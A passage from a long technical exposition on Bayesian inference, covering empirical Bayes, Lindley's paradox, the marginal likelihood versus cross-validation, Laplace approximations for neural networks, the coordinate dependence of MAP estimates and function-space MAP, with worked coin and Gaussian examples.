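The change to non-centred variables introduces a factor of τ that cancels the 1/τ in the prior's normalising constant. This leaves only the penalised loss, and we can make its penalty as small as we like by increasing τ and shrinking ξ. Statisticians often prefer non-centred variables for sampling from a posterior, so an optimiser run on a model written for sampling may be minimising this objective.

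Dunlop and colleagues prove that if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of measured components grows, the centred and evidence-based estimates both converge to the true hyperparameters. The non-centred estimate converges to the values that minimise the ratio of true to assumed prior variance, which are generally not the true ones. For a common family of random functions with adjustable smoothness, this pushes the amplitude parameter to the largest value allowed.

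The centred method succeeds in the theorem despite its infinite spike at τ² = 0 because the theorem confines the settings to a bounded range on which the prior variances behave regularly. The theorem also requires vanishing noise, which matters in practice. With very many unknowns of true prior variance 2, each measured with noise variance 0.25, the centred method's local peak is at 1.71, and adding more unknowns does not correct it. With noise variance 0.01, the peak is at 1.99. The evidence gives 2 in both cases, consistent with the finding of Dunlop and colleagues that the evidence is more robust to noise.

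### Very wide priors

The evidence is much more sensitive to the width of the prior than the MAP estimate is. Suppose a statistician compares two models of the four measurements, one in which θ is exactly zero and one in which θ is free, with a Gaussian prior of variance τ². The last column of the table is the evidence for the free model divided by the evidence for θ = 0, which equals the product of the two columns before it.

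| τ² | MAP estimate | Likelihood ratio at the estimate | Occam factor | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 55 | 0.21 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 85 | 0.21 | 18 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 90 | 0.049 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 90 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 90 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |

At τ² = 2 the evidence ratio is about 18 to 1 in favour of the free model. At τ² = 1,000,000 it is about 22 to 1 against, even though the sample mean is three standard errors from zero. The MAP estimate only moves from 1.33 to 1.50 between these two settings, and the posterior is just as stable. This is the Lindley–Bartlett effect, also known as Lindley's paradox.

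The calculation is correct. A prior with variance one million puts most of its probability on values hundreds of units from zero, so a reading near 1.5 would be surprising. The trouble comes when a statistician chooses a huge variance to express ignorance, without meaning to predict values that far from zero.

An improper flat prior has a constant height c, which is arbitrary because the prior cannot be normalised. Doubling c doubles the evidence but leaves the posterior unchanged, so using the evidence to compare this model with another gives a result that depends on the choice of c. If both models share a parameter with the same flat prior, such as an intercept, c cancels. The same problem affects the improper priors implied by penalties such as SCAD.

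### A sum of cross-validation scores

The evidence is closely related to cross-validation. By the product rule of probability,

log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the model predicts one observation from the earlier ones, and the first prediction uses only the prior. In the running example, increasing the prior variance from 10,000 to one million divides the predicted density of the first reading by ten and barely changes the densities of the other three.

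The total is the same for any ordering of the data. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, use this to prove that the log evidence is the sum of cross-validation scores for p = 1, 2, …, n. The score for p is the average log predictive density when p of the n observations are held out and each is predicted from the remaining n − p, taken over all possible choices of the p observations. Ordinary cross-validation uses a single p, usually a small one, but the evidence also includes predictions from very little data or none. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), a review, calls it "a bit odd" to use validation sets as large as the whole data set.

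The early predictions have a large influence. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line with slope 0.5 and noise variance 1, then compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. They tried three variances for the Gaussian prior on the slope and the quadratic coefficient.

| Prior variance | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.8 | −155.6 | −156.1 |
| 1 | −158.8 | −156.3 | −157.8 |
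| 10,000 | −158.8 | −160.8 | −166.9 |

The entries are log evidences. The two narrower priors correctly favour the line, but the widest favours the constant by about 7 to 1. Fong and Holmes propose scoring predictions only after the model has trained on a preparatory share of the data, such as 10% or 50%. With either share, the line scored higher than the constant under all three priors. But the analyst has to choose the share, and the score can no longer be interpreted exactly as a probability of the data.

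### Evidence and performance on new data

The evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that most people in machine learning instead want to know how well the model will predict after training.

One experiment used 100 noisy observations of a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, whose coefficients shrink as frequency rises. It compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three, using a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fits the true function much better, but its log evidence is 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. After about 50 observations the larger model predicts new points better, yet its evidence stays lower until 297 observations, because the evidence also counts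 its poor early predictions. This mismatch between evidence and prediction came from a prior that was far too wide for the higher frequencies. A prior whose width shrinks with frequency, as the true coefficients do, gave good predictions at both small and large sample sizes.

Maximising the evidence can also overfit. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the average curve of a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over functions, and trained the network by maximising the evidence. The result followed the training points closely but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. MacKay describes the extreme case as the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has enormous evidence. He would give such hypotheses tiny prior probabilities. Maximising the evidence alone leaves out these prior probabilities, and the risk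 of overfitting grows with the number of settings being adjusted.

Lotfi and colleagues also ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image data sets. They estimated the evidence with the Laplace approximation at several fixed penalty strengths. With a strong penalty, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. With weaker penalties the relationship reversed, although the penalty had little effect on accuracy itself. This experiment cannot separate the faults of the evidence from those of the approximation, which covers only one of the many peaks in a neural network's posterior. In their simplest example, a parameter w affects the data only through sin(w) and has a uniform prior between −a and a. Widening the range adds more equally good peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate includes only one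 peak and keeps falling.

As a remedy, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first terms of the sum, much as Fong and Holmes suggest. In the experiment with waves, conditioning on 85 of the 100 observations gave 28.9 for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. The conditional marginal likelihood also correlated positively with the networks' test accuracy at both strong and weak penalties, except among the largest and most overconfident networks. ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* replies that this measure is close to cross-validation. It finds that scoring held-out points one at a time is often more reliable for choosing a model that generalises, and gives a linear regression example in which all these criteria can fail.

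### Tuning the penalties of neural networks

Cross-validating a separate penalty for every layer of a neural network is impractical, because each combination requires a new training run. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, instead adjust the penalties during training. They train the weights on the usual penalised loss, pause every few passes through the data to compute the Laplace evidence, and take gradient steps on the prior variances to raise it. The evidence depends on a matrix of second derivatives that is too large to use in full, so they approximate it by keeping only a block for each layer or only the diagonal.

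On eight small regression data sets, evidence-based training matched or beat Bayesian predictions with cross-validated settings on six, despite predicting with a single estimate of the weights. It did badly on a yacht data set, where its negative log-likelihood was 5.9 with the most complete approximation, compared with 1.0 for the cross-validated method. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, it raised accuracy from 77.4% to 80.5% for a convolutional network and from 83.7% to 86.1% for a residual one. With augmentation, the baseline matched its accuracy, but the evidence-trained network still gave better probabilities. Training took about twice as long as a single ordinary run, the same time as trying two settings by cross-validation.

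Immer and colleagues compared about 40 networks of different sizes on each data set. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on a set of clothing images. These correlations are much higher than those Lotfi and colleagues found with fixed penalties, and tuning the penalties explains much of the difference. When Lotfi and colleagues used the same procedure to optimise the prior variances before comparing networks, the correlation became positive. But it stayed negative among the convolutional networks when they used one variance for the whole network, and they see no general rule for how many variances to tune.

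Recent work still uses the Laplace approximation but makes its assumptions explicit. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes it as a local estimate around one trained solution, and points out that using pretrained weights as the MAP estimate is itself an approximation unless the weight decay in training matched the assumed prior. If the weights are not at the posterior's peak, the first-derivative term that the derivation dropped is not zero. *laplax* (2025), a software library, notes that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning. It offers a version that replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, which keeps the Gaussian well defined even away from the peak. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reports that the unmodified Laplace approximation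 is known to underfit severely and can be unstable because it depends on the choice of coordinates.

Another response is to sample instead of maximising. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) uses the Laplace approximation to integrate out most of the parameters and then samples the few that remain, so the result reflects uncertainty about the prior's width. This still requires a prior for the width. Fortuin (2026) argues more generally, in a workshop talk on model choice, that there is no practical universal definition of a simple model, and that a model is simple only relative to a prior or a way of representing it.

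## How the peak moves when the parameters are rewritten

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak, and the position of that peak depends on the coordinates. A statistician can describe a coin by its probability of heads θ, by the odds θ/(1 − θ), or by the log-odds. Switching between these descriptions, called reparametrisation, changes no belief about the coin, but it can move the MAP estimate to a different probability of heads.

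### The Jacobian

Suppose φ is a smooth, one-to-one function of θ. A narrow interval of θ corresponds to a narrow interval of φ, and both hold the same probability. Their widths differ, however, and density is probability divided by width. The two densities are therefore related by

p(φ) = p(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The extra factor is the Jacobian. With several parameters, it is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. A linear change, such as metres to centimetres, has a constant Jacobian, so the peak stays at the same point, expressed in the new units. A nonlinear change can make the factor vary with θ, which can move the peak.

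After the four measurements, the posterior for θ is Gaussian with mean 1.0 and variance 1/6. Suppose θ is the logarithm of a concentration, and the statistician wants the concentration, φ = e^θ. The Jacobian, e^(−θ), gives more weight to smaller values, so the posterior for φ peaks at e^(0.83), or 2.30, whereas converting the estimate θ = 1.0 gives 2.72. *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators* (Druilhet and Marin, 2007) uses this pair of models to introduce the problem.

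### Ten heads in ten throws

A coin lands heads in all ten of ten throws, and the prior for θ, the probability of heads, is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior density is 11θ¹⁰, which is highest at θ = 1. The MAP estimate is therefore 1, which would mean the coin never lands tails.

For the log-odds, the Jacobian is θ(1 − θ), so the density is proportional to θ¹¹(1 − θ). It peaks at θ = 11/12, where the log-odds are log 11, or 2.40. The Jacobian has the same form as the likelihood of an extra head and an extra tail, so the estimate is the frequency of heads after adding those two imaginary throws.

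| Coordinates | Posterior density, as a function of θ | MAP estimate, as a probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | θ¹⁰ | 1.0 |
| Log-odds | θ¹¹(1 − θ) | 11/12 = 0.917 |
| Odds | θ¹⁰(1 − θ)² | 10/12 = 0.833 |

Druilhet and Marin consider one head in one throw, where the three estimates are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. By the last estimate, a single head is evidence for a coin that favours tails. This happens because the odds scale is asymmetric. Coins that favour tails occupy the interval from 0 to 1, while those that favour heads are spread from 1 to infinity, which lowers their density.

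The likelihood has one factor per throw, but the Jacobian appears only once, so the estimates get closer together with more data. After 1,000 heads in 1,000 throws, they are 1.0, 0.999 and 0.998. In a model with many parameters that the data barely determine, the disagreement can persist.

*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner et al., 2023) shows that a suitable choice of coordinates can put the peak anywhere. For example, if φ = (θ − 0.3)³, the Jacobian |dθ/dφ| = 1/(3(θ − 0.3)²) is infinite at θ = 0.3, so the MAP estimate after ten heads is θ = 0.3.

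### What does not move

The maximum likelihood estimate describes the same coin however we write the parameter. The likelihood is a probability of the data, not of θ, so rewriting the parameter adds no Jacobian factor. If ten tosses all land heads, the estimated probability of heads is θ = 1, which is equivalent to infinite log-odds.

The probability of any given interval doesn't change either. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%, and so is the probability that the log-odds exceed log 9.

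The posterior mean of θ is 11/12 in every coordinate system, because the Jacobian in the density cancels the change in the width of the intervals over which we integrate. It equals the log-odds peak here, as it does for any posterior proportional to a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ. The mean of the log-odds is a different quantity. It is 2.93, which converts to a probability of 0.949, not 11/12. A case study by the developers of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, also contrasts posterior expectations and the maximum likelihood estimate, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates, with the posterior mode, which does.

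Highest-density intervals move with the peak. For the same posterior, the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1 when we use the density of θ, and from 0.66 to 0.996 when we use the density of the log-odds and convert back to θ.

### One penalty, several priors

Rewriting a penalised loss in new coordinates only substitutes variables, with no Jacobian factor, so each model keeps the same loss and the same model minimises it. However, reading the penalty as a negative log-density in the new coordinates generally gives a different prior.

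The running example adds the penalty θ² to the negative log-likelihood. In terms of φ = e^θ the penalty becomes (log φ)², and the penalised loss has its minimum at φ = 2.72, which is again θ = 1.0. If we interpret the penalty as a negative log-density over θ, the prior for θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.5. If we interpret it as a negative log-density over φ, the prior for θ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The estimate is the peak of the posterior density over θ under the first prior, and of the posterior density over φ under the second. A squared penalty is therefore equivalent to a zero-mean Gaussian prior only relative to a choice of coordinates.

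The coin gives a more extreme example. A zero penalty on θ corresponds to a uniform prior, but a zero penalty on the log-odds corresponds to an improper flat prior, which gives no proper posterior after ten heads and no tails. Conversely, a uniform prior on θ becomes the penalty −log θ − log(1 − θ) on the log-odds. When the log-odds are large, this penalty grows in proportion to their absolute value, as a lasso penalty does. Maximising the posterior density of the log-odds therefore regularises the estimate, even though the prior is flat in θ.

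Applying the same penalty formula in new coordinates produces a different penalty and usually a different estimate. Klebanov, Sikorski and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework*, raise this objection to common smoothness penalties for estimating a whole prior density. Two statisticians with equivalent models get inconsistent results if each penalises roughness in their own coordinates. Klebanov and colleagues instead use a penalty based on the expected information from the data, which is the same in all coordinates.

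Software has to choose which peak to report. Stan's optimiser searches over unbounded coordinates, such as the log-odds of a probability, and Stan's *Optimization* page describes an option, off by default, to include the Jacobian. With a uniform prior and two heads in ten throws, the estimated probability of heads is 0.20 with the option off and 0.25 with it on. The page uses the name MAP only for the second estimate and calls the first a (regularised) maximum likelihood estimate, but both are posterior modes. The first is the peak in the coordinates the user declared, and the second is the peak in the unbounded coordinates, as Stan's *General configuration* specifies.

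Modellers rarely transform a prior exactly when they change parameters. Stan's *Theoretical and practical background* cites Andrew Gelman's observation that people tend to use certain natural families of priors, so changing the parameters often changes the model. Someone who switches from probabilities to log-odds will probably replace the uniform prior with a Gaussian, and the estimate then changes because both the parameters and the prior have changed.

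### Dividing by the Fisher information

A density needs a unit of width, and each coordinate system supplies a different one. Druilhet and Marin propose taking the unit from the model. The Fisher information I(θ) measures how quickly the distribution of the data changes as θ changes. In new coordinates it becomes I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so its square root picks up exactly the same Jacobian as the posterior density. The ratio

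p(θ|D) / √det I(θ)

is therefore the same in every coordinate system, and so is the model at which it peaks. The denominator is the Jeffreys measure, which many statisticians also use as an uninformative prior.

For the coin, the Fisher information I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) per throw. With a uniform prior and ten heads in ten throws, the posterior density divided by √I(θ) is proportional to θ^10.5 (1 − θ)^0.5, which peaks at 21/22, or about 0.955. After one head in one throw, it peaks at 3/4.

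*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (Cerquides, 2021) uses the Fisher information to place the possible coins along a quarter of a circle of radius 2. The distance along the arc between coins with θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6 is 0.20, but between 0 and 0.1 it is 0.64, because data distinguish the second pair more easily. One common prior is uniform along the arc, although its density in θ is infinite at 0 and 1 and lowest at 0.5, which makes it appear to favour biased coins. Measuring density along the arc can also move a mode a long way, from about 0.045 to 0.26 in one lopsided distribution that Cerquides plots.

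In linear regression with known Gaussian noise, the Fisher information does not depend on the coefficients. Dividing the posterior density by the square root of its determinant therefore does not move the peak, so the ridge and lasso estimates are the invariant ones. This makes the regression coefficients a natural set of coordinates for the usual pairing of penalty and prior in the models where people most often use it.

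In other cases, one drawback of the repair is that it adds ½ log det I(θ) to the penalty, which then depends on the experiment as well as on beliefs about θ. Druilhet and Marin discuss exponential lifetimes with failure rate θ. If the study waits for every failure, I(θ) is proportional to 1/θ². If it stops at a time x₀, I(θ) is proportional to (1 − exp(−θx₀))/θ². If every item happens to fail before x₀, the two designs give the same likelihood, but the same prior leads to different estimates.

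The repair may also remove the regularisation. With the Jeffreys prior, the prior and the denominator cancel, leaving the maximum likelihood estimate. Druilhet and Marin count this as an advantage because it reconciles Bayesian and frequentist statistics, but for ten heads it gives 1.0 again. Dividing the posterior density by the prior density is also invariant, and it always returns the maximum likelihood estimate. Invariance alone therefore does not determine which measure to use.

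Some models have no usable Fisher information, and models with parameters of no direct interest need a further choice of measure. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors*, Lee, Caron and colleagues (2018) call the lack of invariance perhaps a more fundamental problem than MAP only approximating a proper Bayesian decision. They give the same corrected formula, but their algorithms compute ordinary MAP estimates. They justify this mainly by the extra computation the alternatives need.

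*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) treats the problem as less serious because, in any real application, a meaningful division of the parameter space into finite cells removes it. This works if the application supplies the cells, for example through a tolerance that matters to the user. Otherwise the cells depend on the coordinates we choose, and so does the most probable cell. After ten heads, if we divide θ into cells of width 0.01, the most probable cell is 0.99 to 1. If we divide the log-odds into cells of width 1 starting from zero, the most probable cell is 2 to 3, which corresponds to θ between 0.88 and 0.95.

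### The most probable function

The weights of a neural network matter only through the function they compute. Wolpert argued in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* (1993) that a Bayesian who wants a single answer should therefore look for the most probable function, and that ordinary training with weight decay does not find it.

To define a density over functions, evaluate the network at many inputs and list its outputs as one long vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights. A small cube of weights maps to a small patch of output vectors, whose volume is √det(JᵀJ) times that of the cube. The patch holds the same probability, so its density is lower by that factor. Adding the log-likelihood gives the objective to maximise:

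log p(D|θ) + log p(θ) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

Rewriting the weights in other coordinates adds the same log-Jacobian to the log-prior and to ½ log det(JᵀJ). The objective subtracts ½ log det(JᵀJ) from the log-prior, so the two additions cancel.

Qiu and colleagues replace the list of inputs with an average over a distribution of inputs. This distribution determines how to measure the distance between two functions. For an image classifier, it might cover only natural images, since the outputs on other inputs don't matter.

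Function-space MAP still depends partly on coordinates, because it requires a choice of scale for the outputs. If the coin is a model with one weight, the log-odds, the method estimates the probability of heads as 1.0 when the output is that probability and as 11/12 when the output is the log-odds.

We also cannot absorb the new term into the prior. Wolpert argues that this changes the posterior mean, which needed no correction. After ten heads, a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ) would put the peak in θ at 11/12, but it would also lower the posterior mean from 0.917 to 0.857.

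### Flat minima

The log-determinant is low when changes in the weights hardly affect the outputs. If the network fits the data well, JᵀJ at the training inputs also approximates the curvature of the squared-error loss. Function-space MAP therefore favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, and some researchers associate such minima with better performance on new data. In Wolpert's related interpretation, the term favours functions with short descriptions, because weights that need little precision take few bits to write down.

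Such functions need not have small weights. Wolpert's example is a network that outputs tanh(w), with one weight for each input. The correction adds 2 log cosh(w) to the objective, which pushes w away from zero, towards the region where tanh is nearly constant. With a single observation and no weight decay, the weight goes to infinity. With weight decay, the weight stays finite, but the outputs are larger than under ordinary training.

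Qiu and colleagues tested function-space MAP on curves made of sine and cosine waves with 100 frequencies. The coefficient of each wave was tanh(θᵢ), with each θᵢ drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10. The functions it found had much higher posterior density than those from ordinary MAP, lay in flatter minima and had lower test error over a wide range of sample sizes. With few samples, ordinary MAP fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the noise, while the training error of function-space MAP stayed near the true noise level of 0.1.

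This experiment suits function-space MAP because the model matched the process that generated the data, and about 84% of the true coefficients were larger than 0.96 in absolute value, a size the log-determinant favours. When Qiu and colleagues assumed noise ten times larger than the true noise, the log-determinant outweighed the data, and function-space MAP did worse than ordinary MAP. Function-space MAP also lost accuracy when the distribution of inputs covered only the middle tenth of the test range.

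In a small regression model with two bumps, Qiu and colleagues found that function-space MAP was closer to the posterior average of the functions than ordinary MAP was, but only when the prior on the weights was wide.

### Infinite density from symmetry

Two hidden units in a network can swap places without changing the function. If they have identical weights, increasing an incoming weight of one and reducing the matching weight of the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. The determinant of JᵀJ is then zero, so the objective is infinite whatever the data are. Qiu and colleagues prove that the same happens with any such symmetry, at any weights the symmetry leaves unchanged. Almost every neural network has hidden units that can swap places, so the exact objective is useless for almost all networks.

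Wolpert had already found particular cases, including networks with duplicate hidden units or a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero. He saw them partly as an argument for sharing weights and removing units during training. He wrote that the prior would have to fall to zero at these points, but slowly enough to still somewhat favour the area around them.

Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, have another symmetry. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The determinant is therefore zero at every setting of the weights, so it can't be used to rank them. Leaving the directions with zero eigenvalues out of the determinant solves this problem.

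For the other symmetries, Qiu and colleagues add a small constant ε to the diagonal of the matrix, which keeps the determinant above zero. The determinant still takes far too much computation for a large network, so they also choose ε to be large compared with the matrix's eigenvalues. The log-determinant then reduces to how much the outputs change, on average, when small random noise is added to the weights. Their method, L-MAP, penalises this change. Computing the penalty needs only forward passes through the network.

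The shortcut no longer meets the original goal, because the constant ε does not transform along with the matrix and L-MAP therefore depends on the coordinates of the weights. Even rescaling a single weight changes the L-MAP penalty, though it leaves ordinary MAP unchanged if the prior is rescaled to match.

### Does it matter in practice?

Qiu and colleagues compared L-MAP with ordinary MAP on eight small regression data sets from the UCI repository, and L-MAP had lower test error on seven. It reduced the error on white wine quality from 0.758 to 0.714, about two standard errors, and on concrete strength from 0.272 to 0.261, less than one standard error. On CIFAR-10 images, L-MAP's accuracy was 95.6% and MAP's was 95.4%. With a larger network first trained on another image collection, the accuracies were 96.4% and 96.3%, and L-MAP reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and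 its accuracy from 2.6% to 2.1%.

The gains in accuracy are small, and Qiu and colleagues doubt that the lack of invariance matters much in practice. Nobody changes a network's coordinates during training, and researchers developed today's architectures and training methods around the standard coordinates. Qiu and colleagues expect function-space MAP to help most when the prior is well motivated, which is rarely true of a prior on network weights. But L-MAP is only a rough, coordinate-dependent approximation to the exact method, so its results are weak evidence about how much exact invariance would help.

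*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) offers an alternative to L-MAP. It also finds the correction term infeasible for large networks, and replaces it with a different probabilistic model that regularises both the weights and the function. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) call the lack of invariance a fundamental flaw in Bayesian neural networks. Their concern is uncertainty, not the choice of one set of weights. An exact posterior gives the same probabilities in any coordinates, but a Gaussian approximation in weight space may assign different densities to weights that compute the same function. They draw samples with a random process that follows the geometry of the functions, and report a better fit to the posterior. The case for invariance is stronger here, because the width of the approximation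 directly determines the stated uncertainty.

### When the unknown is a whole function

In an inverse problem the unknown may be a function that no finite list of parameters can describe, such as the density of tissue at every point in a body. A probability density then has no meaning, because there is no unit of volume. A ball in an infinite-dimensional space contains infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal size, so if they all have the same positive volume, the larger ball has infinite volume.

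In 2013, Dashti and colleagues proposed a definition of a mode that avoids densities. A point is a mode if the probability of a small ball centred on it, divided by the highest probability of any ball of the same radius, approaches one as the radius shrinks to zero. With Gaussian priors and noise, finding a mode under this definition means minimising the usual misfit plus a squared penalty.

Under this definition, some priors with hard bounds have no mode. *Generalized Modes in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a density that falls in a straight line from its maximum at 0 to zero at 1. Half of any small ball around 0 lies outside the allowed range, so it contains only about half as much probability as a ball of the same size just inside. The ratio at 0 therefore approaches one half. At any other point x in the range it approaches 1 − x, which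 is less than one, so the distribution has no mode. The same is true of the coin after ten heads, whose density is highest at the edge, θ = 1.

Bounds are common in applications. In X-ray imaging, for example, tissue can absorb radiation but not emit it. Clason and colleagues study random functions that are sums of fixed shapes weighted by uniformly distributed coefficients. If the data push a coefficient to its bound, the posterior generally has no mode in the sense of Dashti and colleagues.

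Generalised MAP estimation lets the centre of the ball move as the radius shrinks, provided that the centre converges to the point in question. This recovers the coin's mode at 1.0, because a ball of radius r can be centred at 1 − r. For the uniform priors, the generalised MAP estimates are the functions within the bounds that have the smallest misfit, as with an ordinary hard constraint. The estimate still depends on the coordinates, because a ball requires a measure of distance. If we measure the distance between coins by their log-odds, the estimate is 11/12.

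## The whole posterior compared with its peak

A MAP estimate keeps one point of the posterior and discards the rest. Decision theory gives a short argument for keeping the whole posterior. But the argument assumes that the prior is right, and in some sparse problems the peak estimates the parameters far better than the rest of the posterior does.

### Choosing by expected loss

The argument has three premises. The prior and the likelihood express what the statistician believes. A loss function L(a, θ) gives the cost of taking action a when the parameter is θ. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. After the data arrive, beliefs about θ are given by the posterior, so the best action minimises

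∫ L(a, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The integral runs over the whole posterior, and the peak has no special role in it.

If the action is to report a number, the minimiser is called a Bayes estimator. Different losses yield the posterior mean, the median or another quantile (Bassett and Deride, 2018, *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*). Polson and Scott note that the mode is provably suboptimal under many traditional losses. They cite realistic examples, from Park and Casella and from Hans, where the posterior mean under the lasso's prior clearly outperforms the lasso in both prediction and estimation.

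Many decisions don't require an estimate of θ. Suppose that in the running example a machine fails if θ exceeds 1.5, a failure costs 20 and a repair costs 1. The posterior probability of failure is 11%, so leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of 2.2, and repairing it is better. Someone who used only the MAP estimate of 1.0 might conclude that the machine is safe, because 1.0 is below 1.5.

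Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to the safety of AI agents. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory with posterior probability 90%, and a 50% chance under another theory with posterior probability 10%. Using only the more probable theory gives a risk of 0.1%, while averaging over both gives 5.1%. Bengio and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the true probability of harm. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, take the largest product, and divide it by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, because the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its prior probability. In the example, the less probable theory determines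 the bound. Nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, however, and a cautious guess makes the bound loose.

### Predicting with the average

A prediction is also an action, and it is commonly graded by the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster believes the outcomes have probabilities p and announces q, the expected score is Σ p log q, which is highest when q = p. The best prediction under this score is therefore the predictive average, ∫ p(new data|θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

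After ten heads in ten throws, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the MAP estimate is 1. This estimate gives tails a probability of 0, so a single tail would incur an infinite log loss. Averaging the predictions over the whole posterior gives tails a probability of 1/12.

The MAP estimate in log-odds, 11/12, also gives a probability of 1/12 for tails on the next throw, but it underestimates the chance of tails on both of the next two. It gives two tails a probability of 1/144, whereas the predictive average gives 1/78, nearly twice as much. A first tail would be evidence that the coin lands tails fairly often, which makes a second more likely. No single value of θ can reproduce this, because throws of a coin with a known θ are independent.

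The gain from averaging can be small. In the running example, the predictive variance for the next reading is 1 with the MAP estimate and 1.17 with averaging, and the expected log scores differ by only 0.006. Such differences add up, so averaging matters more when a model has many parameters that the data barely determine.

One result in favour of averaging does not depend on believing the prior. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression* (Ročková, 2024) reports that Aitchison showed that, for Gaussian data, the predictive average under a flat prior beats the maximum likelihood prediction whatever the true parameter is. The two are compared by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the next observation, averaged over possible data sets. With four readings of noise variance 1, this divergence is 0.125 for the maximum likelihood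 prediction and 0.112 for the average. With one reading, the values are 0.50 and 0.35.

### Is the MAP estimate optimal for 0–1 loss?

Defenders of MAP estimation often reply that it also minimises an expected loss. The 0–1 loss is 0 if the estimate lies within a distance r of the true value and 1 otherwise. The expected loss is one minus the posterior probability of the interval of half-width r around the estimate, so the best estimate is the centre of the most probable interval of that width. Textbooks then let r shrink to zero and conclude that the best estimate converges to the MAP estimate.

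Bassett and Deride show that this conclusion is false in general. As the interval shrinks, its probability divided by its width approaches the density at each fixed θ, but the θ that maximises this ratio need not converge to the θ that maximises the density.

Their counterexample is a continuous density with a single highest point, a sharp cusp of height 1 at θ = 0. The density also has a narrow plateau at each whole number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with height 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and width about 2⁻ⁿ. Every plateau is lower than the peak, but a narrow interval can hold more probability on a plateau because the density falls quickly on both sides of the cusp. With r = 1/32, the interval around 0 holds 5.2% of the probability, and the best interval, on the plateau at 4, holds 5.9%. With r = 1/512, the best interval is on the plateau at 8. As r shrinks, the best estimate goes to infinity, while the MAP estimate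 stays at 0.

Bassett and Deride also show that every limit of the best estimates is a MAP estimate if, for some height, the region where the posterior density exceeds that height is bounded and has an interior. The counterexample fails this condition because infinitely many plateaus rise above any height below 1. All posteriors with a single peak in the strict sense (quasiconcave densities) satisfy it, including all log-concave ones. The usual argument is therefore correct for ridge regression and the lasso with Gaussian noise.

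Even where the limit holds, few people would choose this loss for a continuous parameter. With r = 0.01 in the running example, the MAP estimate has a 98.0% chance of being counted as wrong, compared with 99.1% for an estimate of 1.5, and the loss treats an error of 0.02 as no better than an error of 2. Both chances approach 100% as r shrinks. The interval depends on the coordinates, so the 0–1 loss shares that weakness of the MAP estimate. The loss makes much more sense when the unknown has a few possible values, such as which of four dice someone rolled.

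### Peaks far from typical values

In high dimensions, the peak of a distribution may be unlike almost every draw from it. The density of a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian is highest at the origin, where it is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a typical draw. But the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹. The product of density and volume is largest at r = √999, or about 31.6, and more than 99% of draws lie between 29 and 34 from the origin.

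The origin is also the posterior mean, so it still has the smallest expected squared error. Problems arise when a point estimate is used to compute quantities that are not linear in the parameters. Suppose an instrument takes four readings of each of 1,000 unknown quantities, with the noise and prior of the running example. The squares of the true values add up to about 500, but the squares of the MAP estimates add up to about 333, because each estimate is shrunk towards zero. The posterior average of the sum of squares is about 500, because it also includes the posterior variance of 1/6 for each quantity, or 167 in total.

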